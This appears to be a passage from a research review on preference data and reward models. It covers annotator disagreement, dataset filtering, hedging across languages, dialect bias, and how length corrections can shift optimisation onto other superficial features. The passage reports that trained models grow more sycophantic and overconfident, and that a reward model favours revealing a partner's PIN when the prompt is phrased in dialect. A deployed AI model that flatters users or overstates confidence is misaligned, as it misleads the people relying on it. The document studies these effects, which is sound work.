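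Annotators can also split when both responses are good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. The researchers take this as evidence of several valid points of view. However, participants accepted about 65% of all responses, and if those acceptances had been distributed at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure therefore shows that people found most responses acceptable, but not that they had coherent reasons for differing. It is still a reason not to treat every rejected response as bad.

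### How reward models score a split vote

The Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of zero both when annotators are evenly split between two responses and when they are all indifferent. A reward model that gives each response a single score therefore cannot distinguish a feature that nobody cares about from one that half of users love and half dislike.

In practice, reward models don't reliably give two responses similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, combined across annotators, and tested it on 500 held-out pairs of responses.

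| Annotators' votes | Average gap between the two scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
| Split | 1.22 |
| Split, with strong preferences both ways | 1.34 |

The gap between the two responses' scores was larger for the strongest splits than for splits in general. A language model trained on such scores would learn to satisfy one side almost as firmly as if all the annotators had agreed. Training the reward model on every individual vote didn't solve the problem. With a Bradley-Terry reward model trained that way on MultiPref, using the smaller gap to tell a strongly split pair from another pair would have worked only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance.

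One remedy is to predict the spread of people's judgments as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that treat each response's reward as a bell curve, which is wide when people are likely to differ. On MultiPref, this raised the rate of correctly picking out the split pair to about 62%, without reducing accuracy at predicting individual votes. The models would still miss many splits, and the spread does not show whether people differ because of error, taste or need.

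AI judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner in 73.8% of split pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. In six cases, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge ruled against that model in five. A judge that penalises clarifying questions discourages what is often the best response when users need different things from the same request.

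### Filtering out the disagreement

The researchers could study HelpSteer2's disagreements only because they obtained annotations the original release had left out. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) in *HelpSteer2*, three annotators scored each response, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more people scored it. The team kept the three scores closest to one another, then dropped the pair if these still differed by more than two points. This last step removed about 10% of the pairs. This filtering and other checks removed about half of all annotations.

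Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Better instructions and training for annotators probably explain some of the rise, but removing scores that differ from the others also raises agreement, whether or not those scores were wrong. The team acknowledged that differences "can also stem from inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". Its quality checks also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, which would exclude careless people but also anyone whose preferences consistently differed from the majority's.

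A later NVIDIA dataset used a similar rule. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain that they excluded large disagreements because the task might be "overly subjective" or annotators might have missed something important. The rule therefore treated differences of taste and annotator mistakes the same way. It can also have a large effect on pairs that stay in the dataset. Suppose five annotators compare a detailed answer with a brief one, and three prefer the detailed one. The dataset keeps only the three closest judgements, which are the three votes for detail, so it records a unanimous preference.

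Such a rule can make a feature look less contentious than it is. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, down from 0.26 in an earlier dataset, and welcome this as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. That may be right, but verbosity was also the most common cause of split votes in HelpSteer2, and we would also expect a correlation near zero if some annotators rewarded verbosity and others penalised it. A designer who saw only the filtered scores could easily conclude that length was superficial.

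NVIDIA has since released the individual annotations. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) urge others to do the same. They want developers to remove misclicks and misunderstandings but keep legitimate variation, though they admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

### One feature in several datasets

Most studies of preference data begin with a list of features to test, so they can miss preferences that nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds features without such a list:

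1. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives the difference between them. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four apply to any one pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a difference is pronounced and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
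3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant.

On average, using these features to predict choices achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The results are correlational, so they do not show that a feature caused anyone's choice.

The researchers analysed seven datasets: votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), PRISM, HH-RLHF (an early collection from Anthropic), Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 training data, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers. On Reddit, informal language raised a comment's chance of winning by seven percentage points, and jokes also helped. Annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked both, and in PRISM an informal tone had the largest negative effect of any feature compared. Findeis and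 colleagues found a similar difference between datasets for politeness.

A designer with only the Reddit data would conclude that jokes improve a response, while one with only HH-RLHF would conclude that they make it worse. Combining datasets, as developers commonly do, can lead to a third mistake, which is to treat a feature as superficial when people in both datasets care about it. If informality helps by seven points in one dataset and hurts by seven in another of equal size, its average effect is zero.

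The datasets differ in purpose as well as in people, so instability across them would be a poor reason to call a correlation spurious, even though it is one of the most common reasons given. Reddit readers rank comments by other people, and may open a thread partly to be entertained. PRISM participants were often discussing abortion or religion with a machine. The same person could enjoy a joke in one setting and resent it in the other, so the conflict seems to come at least partly from the difference in purpose.

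A feature can also appear to have no effect because the responses hardly vary in it. If every answer is equally warm, for example, annotators' choices can't show whether they value warmth. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to hold conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, so they differed more in content.

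The best evidence of taste comes from comparing people within one dataset. In Community Alignment, annotators generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but they varied more on this than on any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimated an average weight of −0.37 on paragraphs, with a standard deviation between annotators of 0.42, which implies that about 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Weights learned from some of a person's conversations slightly improved predictions about that person's other conversations, as we would expect if tastes are lasting. Chen and colleagues also found evidence of stable individual weights on length in PRISM.

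### Sixty users who want detail and forty who want brevity

Suppose that 60 of 100 users want a detailed answer and 40 want a brief one, that the answers are otherwise equally good, and that annotators split in the same proportions. The best-fitting single reward for all users scores the detailed answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward that ignores detail scores the two answers equally. A reward conditioned on the user favors the detailed answer for the 60 and the brief one for the 40.

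Suppose the language model always gives the higher-scoring answer and, when the scores are equal, gives a detailed answer half the time, as it did at the start.

| Reward | Lead for detail | Detail-seekers satisfied | Brevity-seekers satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.41 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Invariant | 0 | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| Conditioned on the user | Positive for 60, negative for 40 | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 |

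The pooled reward satisfies more people than the invariant one, but it never satisfies those who want brief answers. The invariant reward satisfies some of them but fails a larger number of users who want detail. Its result also depends on the starting model. If a share d of users get detailed answers regardless of their wishes, the share satisfied is 0.6d + 0.4(1 − d), or 0.4 + 0.2d. A starting model that gave detailed answers 20% of the time would satisfy only 44 of 100 users.

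Personalisation scores 100 only if the reward model correctly predicts what each user wants. If its predictions are right for 55% of each group, it satisfies 55 users, fewer than if everyone got detail. It has to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than the pooled reward.

The totals give every preference equal weight, which is reasonable when the difference is one of taste. But if the 40 who want brevity are reading instructions in an emergency, giving them a long answer may do far more harm than giving the 60 a short one. And if the 60 want detail only because long answers feel more reliable, providing it may not help them.

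### Shared preferences that may be mistakes

Annotators can agree with one another, and make the same judgments a week later, and still be wrong. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF annotators disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Doing so reduced an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. Disliking evasive answers is sensible, but a reward model trained on these preferences could also learn to penalise honest doubt.

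In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked. These choices may have been right for their prompts, but a reward model that generalised from them would wrongly penalise answers about sustainability when a user did ask about it.

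In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request reduced a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and voters often chose toxic content over a refusal. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned. They reversed up to 1,000 of them and retrained a reward model, whose accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% with no loss on other subjects. The correction worked as intended, but this result cannot show that the voters were mistaken, because the benchmark's designers had already decided that refusing was correct. Any argument that the voters were mistaken has to rest on the harm the content could do, which vote counts do not measure.

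Disagreement among annotators does not prove that a question is a matter of taste. Suppose three annotators choose the confident answer about the painkiller because it sounds authoritative, while a fourth, a pharmacist, rejects it because the painkiller weakens the effect of only some blood pressure tablets. The pharmacist is right, but a rule that keeps the three closest judgements would discard the pharmacist's vote.

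## Differences between languages and cultures

Most of the preference data that researchers have studied is in English. Conventions for hedging, politeness and directness differ between languages, so a designer who judges a feature superficial from English examples may be wrong about it in other languages.

### Hedges in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) provide the strongest direct evidence in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with example answers that prompted the models to express their certainty. Fluent speakers rated the certainty of GPT-4o's wording as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers.

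GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. It used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers, 53% of its German ones and 42% of its English ones. Linguists have reported similar differences among human speakers, so the model seems to have picked up the habits of each language's speakers.

The researchers then tested how readers react. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who spoke both that language and English. In a task like the one Zhou and colleagues used, each person judged from an answer's opening words whether to rely on it, with 30 geography questions in each language. Because the same people did the task in both languages, one group being more trusting can't alone explain a difference between the languages.

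Participants relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was hedged, moderate or strong. They relied somewhat less on strong wording in German than in English, and French differed little from English at any level of certainty. The researchers left Mandarin out of this comparison because the models had produced almost no hedged wording in it.

To estimate the danger to readers, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two rates, both for strong wording only. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

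| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese is a little over one and a half times the risk in English. Errors were 1.32 times as common in Japanese and reliance was 1.19 times as common, so errors account for more of the gap than reliance does. The calculation includes no hedged answers, so the gap is not evidence that readers discount Japanese hedges. The comparison of the same people in two languages is better evidence about hedges. The calculation is also rough because it combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography answers. The models date from 2024 and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but people's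 reading habits are unlikely to have changed as quickly.

### How much a hedge tells the reader

Readers might reasonably discount hedges in one language and not in another. For example, suppose an assistant answers 100 questions in each of two languages and gets 25 wrong in each, but hedges are rare in one language and customary in the other.

| | Hedges rare | Hedges customary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
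| Right answers with a hedge | 5 of 75 | 40 of 75 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 67% | 33% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 18% | 13% |

Where hedging is customary, a hedged answer is only slightly more likely than average to be wrong, so readers are right to worry less about it.

A designer who thinks hedges are a nuisance might penalize them in both languages. The penalty would apply to 15 answers in one language and 60 in the other, and 40 of those 60 are right answers phrased in the normal way. The assistant would then sound curt in the second language. Training the reward model to ignore hedges would avoid this, but in the language where hedges are rare, it would also ignore a warning that is correct two times in three. Applying the same rule everywhere is therefore not a neutral choice, because its effects differ between languages.

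Calibration is a sound aim in any language, but someone has to find out how much doubt speakers of each language read into each phrase. Translating a list of English hedges won't show this. "It is probably best to check with a pharmacist" might be ordinary advice in a language where people customarily soften instructions, while an English reader might think that checking is optional.

### Values and manner across countries

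Large international studies of preferences mostly concern values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four responses in a local language. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to express different values. Most of these sets contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression.

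In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced responses, but many people leaned in each direction. Twenty-one language models also answered the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all the models leaned, on average, towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's scores.

Some of the variation among people is probably noise. Each person's score came from at most about 14 relevant choices, spread over two dimensions, so even people choosing at random would have had varied scores. Each model's score was an average over the full set of prompts, which would make the models look more uniform. However, noise does not explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

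This study provides little evidence about what manner people prefer. Someone who wants a response to bereavement to mention faith might want it to be blunt or gentle. But the study does show how preference data can miss what people want. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Preference data could also miss how direct people want responses to be, if the responses in a dataset hardly vary in directness.

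Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, come closer to testing manner. They had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. They varied two sets of features:

- Design: an informal tone, emojis, a human name, and changes in the speed and length of replies.
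- Sociability: warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style.

Across all six countries, people sent more messages to the chatbot with both sets of features than to the one with neither. They did not trust it more, and in a game with real incentives they entrusted the two chatbots with the same amount on average.

Brazilian participants who used more humanlike versions of the chatbot were more inclined to use it again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. Japanese participants were less inclined to do any of these when the chatbot had the design features without the extra sociability. They could have been reacting to informality, emojis or slow replies, so this result is not evidence that Japanese users dislike warmth.

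These differences could also be partly due to chance. Each country had about 100 people per version, and the researchers estimated 108 separate effects (six countries, six outcomes and three comparisons). If none of the effects were real, about five would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory and warn that conversations about medical or financial advice might go differently.

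In their other experiment, participants in ten countries rated how humanlike the chatbot seemed on a five-point scale. The average was 3.98 in a group of six countries that included Brazil, India and Nigeria, and 3.29 in a group of the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Within each group, the standard deviation was about 1.2. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring group would rate the chatbot higher than a random person from the other group about a third of the time. A designer who set an assistant's manner by country would therefore get it wrong for many people.

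### What is known about politeness and directness

Of the PRISM participants, 22% asked for politeness in their written instructions for an ideal assistant. The clearest differences that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report were between groups that exist in every country. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points less likely to ask for politeness, and men were about six points less likely.

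The regional differences the researchers highlight concern other values. Participants from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty and asking clarifying questions. Yet linguists find that German speakers tend to use strong wording, and GPT-4o did the same in German. People may want an assistant to be more cautious than they are themselves, so a country's habits of speech don't reliably show what its people want from an AI system. But the participants all wrote in English, and the researchers ran the analysis to suggest hypotheses, not to test them.

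There is also some evidence that assistants change how people write. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, a 2026 experiment, AI drafts moved people's emails away from their own culture's style, and moved them further when the draft's style clashed with it. The argument that interaction partly creates preferences predicts that people would also come to prefer the new style, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

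Evidence on directness, formality and deference is very limited. None of these studies asked people in several countries to choose between a blunt and a deferential version of the same answer, which is the comparison a designer most needs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) describes research on style and politeness in conversations with AI as fragmented, and criticizes some studies for reducing politeness to a few marker words. Designers have good reason to doubt that a rule based on English speakers' preferences will suit everybody, but little evidence about what should replace it.

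### Dialect, a feature worth ignoring

The evidence so far mostly counts against ignoring features, but ignoring one can also protect people. African American English has its own grammar and pronunciation, and many people who don't speak it wrongly regard it as inferior. A reward model that learned this prejudice would serve people who speak African American English badly.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked whether the reward models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 became less accurate, by four percentage points on average and seven at worst, although for five of them the drop could have been chance. One reward model scored a refusal higher than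 an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the answer with a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals. This may be partly because the software's output was unnatural. In earlier tests of the software, speakers of African American English gave its translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. With text written by people, mostly tweets, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. But tweets without prompts are unlike what a reward model normally scores, so this result doesn't rule out bias against the dialect.

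Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found no uniform penalty. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, with the same correct answer to both versions. On average, the models scored the answer higher with the mainstream version for problems about algorithms, and higher with the African American English version for logic and planning. The effects were small, and every model favoured each variety on some kinds of problem.

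Yang compares the scores of one answer under two versions of a question. A reward model could take the same number of points off every answer to a question in dialect without changing how it ranks them. The fall in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying because it means the ranking changed, and training on those scores could teach an assistant to give worse answers to people who write in the dialect.

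A reward model can rightly ignore changes in wording that keep the meaning the same, such as a change of dialect, and still take account of hedging. The two versions of the PIN question mean the same thing, so the same answer is best for both, but adding "I think" to a claim about a painkiller changes how sure the reader should be. Even if annotators consistently preferred mainstream English, an answer written in it would be no more accurate or useful, and rewarding it would disadvantage one group of people for how they speak.

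In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. A reward model should ignore the dialect but not that difference in meaning. If a hedge is customary in a language and doesn't express doubt, a reward model could reasonably ignore it too, but it would still have to recognise the phrases that speakers of that language use when they are in doubt.

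Ignoring the dialect of the prompt is easier to defend than any fixed rule about the dialect of the reply. The reward models favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English, and Mire and colleagues criticise them for steering users away from their own dialect. But they also cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

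### Who the annotators are

Many widely used preference datasets contain only English, and developers often publish little about the annotators. The table covers some of the best-known datasets and CARE, a small dataset that directly concerns culture.

| Dataset | Who judged | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | English |
| UltraFeedback and Nectar | GPT-4 | English |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | English |
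| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | English and 13 others |
| Community Alignment | People in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Several |
| CARE | Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese main annotators | Chinese, Arabic and Japanese |

A dataset's annotators can be less diverse than the number of countries they come from suggests. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 85% of the annotators for general questions were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The annotators for programming questions were more spread out, with 20% in India and 15% in Egypt, but they judged code and explanations in English. About four fifths of all the comparisons are in English. Roughly 560 of some 40,000 are in Japanese, and none are in Arabic or Hindi. A reward model trained on this dataset would learn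 about hedges and politeness mainly from English and apply that to users of every language.

The instructions can also carry assumptions from one language to another. Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset, asked all annotators, including those judging responses in other languages, to justify their choices in English. The guidelines also allowed annotators to assume the user was fluent in English when deciding how heavily to penalise a response in the wrong language. Someone who speaks only Korean could not easily have taken part, and might have judged an English reply to a Korean question more harshly.

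Country is only a rough guide to whose language the data represents, because Americans don't all speak the same variety of English. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as largely white crowdworkers. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets behind the reward models they tested, and hiring more Americans would not necessarily fix that. They suggest that this shortage partly explains the drop in accuracy.

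Local judgements can help even in small numbers. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate how culturally appropriate responses were to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese life. Training on these ratings raised one model's average score out of ten from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese. Additional annotators mostly agreed with the original ratings. But the questions were mainly about content, such as customs and proverbs, where a native speaker can often recognise a mistake. Agreement between two people is much weaker evidence of how deferential an assistant should be to hundreds of millions of Arabic speakers than it is of what a proverb means.

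Recruiting annotators in more countries doesn't show whether their preferences differ because of culture. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators working in languages other than English more often called one response only "slightly better" than the other. This could reflect a cultural habit of mild judgement, but Wang and colleagues think it could also be because a different company managed those annotators, or because their prompts came from an older collection that may have been easier. To separate culture from these other causes, researchers would need to give people in different countries the same pairs of responses, carefully translated, with the same instructions and training.

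## What happens when the wrong feature is removed

Designer bias is a designer's own taste or assumption about quality, built into a reward model as a technical correction. It is harder to notice than annotator bias. If annotators overrate long answers, anyone with the preference data can count their votes and argue about what the votes mean. When a designer underrates long answers, the only trace is a penalty term, a batch of tie labels or an instruction to an AI judge. People who later use the reward model learn that it has less "bias" than before, so the designer's view no longer looks like a choice.

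*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates explanations of why a reward model prefers some responses to others. The researchers keep the explanations that "appear unrelated to substantive response quality", add the features described in them to rejected responses, and retrain the reward model on the results. Everything after the filter is ordinary training with a precise objective, but the filter determines which features the reward model will stop rewarding. Someone who thought warmth was substantive would discard explanations that mention it, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

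*One Bias After Another* is more open about this because it states a "normative target" for length, which readers can then disagree with. The target is that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer, but the paper does not aim for complete neutrality about length.

### How a correction can increase the error

Suppose the true reward of a response is

true reward = 2 × accuracy + 0.5 × detail,

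and that a reward model has learned from annotators who overrate detail:

biased score = 2 × accuracy + 0.8 × detail.

The reward model gives each unit of detail 0.3 points too many. A designer notices, concludes that detail is superficial, and trains the model to ignore it, so the reward becomes 2 × accuracy. Each unit of detail now gets 0.5 points too few, which is a larger error than the original one.

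The larger error leads to more wrong choices. Suppose answer A has one more unit of detail than answer B but is less accurate by x units. A is actually better if 2x is less than 0.5, or x is below 0.25. The biased model scores A higher until x reaches 0.4, so it is wrong when x is between 0.25 and 0.4. The corrected model scores B higher whenever B is more accurate, so it is wrong when x is between 0 and 0.25. Its worst mistake loses almost 0.5 points of true reward, compared with 0.3 for the biased model.

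In practice nobody can look up the true weight of detail. The table shows how the same correction fares under different assumptions about it.

| True weight of detail | Error before removal | Error after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Removing detail from the reward model helps only if its true weight is less than half the learned weight. Suppose the learned weight is 0.8. A designer who believes the true weight is zero will report that removal eliminated an error of 0.8, while one who believes it is 0.5 will report that removal increased the error from 0.3 to 0.5. If they can't agree, halving the learned weight to 0.4 is a reasonable compromise. For any true weight between 0 and 0.8, this limits the error to 0.4, whereas keeping the learned weight or removing it could produce an error of up to 0.8.

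Existing corrections for length show a similar trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tested two of them on RewardBench. They often made reward models more accurate on pairs where the better response was shorter and less accurate where it was longer. Average accuracy can therefore rise or fall depending on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark contains. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and others in which two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

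### What a correction can do to the trained model

A mistaken score causes harm when developers train a language model on it. A correction reduces the reward for one feature, but the language model can still raise its score through the others. Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when training shifts from the corrected feature to another superficial one without improving quality. To detect it, they compare a language model trained with the original reward model against one trained with the corrected version. They classify the outcome by the change in true reward and by whether any superficial feature changed besides the one the designer targeted.

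| Outcome | True reward | Other superficial features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

They add a separate category for corrections whose outcome depends on the audit data, the responses and judgements that a designer uses to measure the bias.

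In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, against a strong Skywork reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each version four times. They then tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, the models had to answer in their own words and state the probability that they were right.

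| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Responses became 17% shorter and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU held up, but the model got far more trivia questions wrong and was slightly more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase and higher confidence for only 0.04, so the model became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often.

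The penalty evidently caused the damage, because training without it left accuracy and confidence where they had started, but it is less clear how. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedges, which reward models already score low, and so redirected training towards confidence. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward for confidence was responsible. The penalty might have hurt accuracy in some other way, for example by discouraging the model from working towards an answer before giving it. The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the four runs at the highest penalty varied a lot. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at that penalty is 0.29 to 0.52, still below the interval of 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. At the middle setting, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

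The experiment counts as harmful substitution because the researchers classed stated confidence as superficial and used trivia accuracy to measure true reward. The classification counts side effects only on superficial features, so a designer who considered confidence relevant to quality would have to call the same result overcorrection. A designer who cared only about multiple-choice questions would find no loss. Designers treat a feature as spurious when they target it, and the other features they class as superficial determine which side effects anyone will look for.

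A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This is plausible because telling people they were wrong usually takes an explanation and some tact, while agreement can be as short as "Sure, take it" in response to the painkiller question.

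The evidence that it does so is weak. The link is a correlation, and it held for six of the eight models. When the researchers used the models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault instead of an AI judge's reading of the responses, the difference shrank to 15 characters and could have been due to chance. In the length penalty experiment, the trained models did not clearly become more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it.

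### Why tests on fixed responses miss the damage

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, as RewardBench does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, however many responses it includes and even if the tester knows the true reward of each one. The following example is a version of their proof.

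1. Responses have three features: length, confidence and accuracy. True reward is accuracy alone, but the reward model gives one point per unit of each.
2. In the fixed test set, the three features are unrelated to one another. The designer removes length, which leaves one point each for confidence and accuracy.
3. Developers use the reward model to train four different language models. In some of them, longer answers tend to be less confident, or more accurate, than shorter ones.
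4. Training that rewards length also brings along whatever accompanies length in that language model's answers. Removing the reward for length therefore removes those accompaniments too.

Removing the reward for length lowers accuracy by 0.5 in suitable units if length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5 in a model's answers, and raises accuracy by the same amount if the correlation is −0.5. The same rule applies to confidence.

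| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Answers get shorter by the same amount in all four cases. The reward model, the correction and the test responses are also the same, so any test on those responses must give the same result in each case. The cases differ in the language models' tendencies, which such tests don't measure.

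Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks all responses in the same order, so its accuracy does not change. But the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point now counts for twice as much relative to the reward, so training will produce a different model.

The remedy is to train a language model with each version of the reward model, or at least have each version pick the best of many candidate answers, and then measure the results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the average changes in true reward and in every listed superficial feature are enough to identify the outcome, which is almost true by definition because they define the outcomes by those changes. Applying this result also requires a measure of true reward and a list of superficial features, the two things people disagree about.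 As a minimum, they recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a language model of a different origin. If the test finds no substitution, that rules it out only among the listed features.

The proof shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Wen and others trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of error. The correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.75 when the reward model picked from a set of candidates and 0.61 when it was used to train a language model. A developer can rely on such a test to tell a good reward model from a terrible one, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a subtle correction helped.

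### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases of this kind and found that none had enough evidence to establish that its correction worked. For five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the survey's own experiments. Twelve papers reported better language models but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. These include ODIN, RRM, Crome and the methods of Wang and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues. The other 13 did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model. No paper measured whether trained models became more confident.

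The corrections may have worked even though the papers do not certify that they did. Most of these papers came out before anyone had proposed the standard, and twelve reports of improvement are some evidence that the corrections often help. Still, readers cannot find out whether a published length correction made an assistant overconfident.

The survey's own experiments tested two corrections on five reward models. One, the calibration of Huang and colleagues, subtracts the average score at each length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But when a reward model is used to choose an answer, only the scores of answers to the same prompt are compared. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three reward models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

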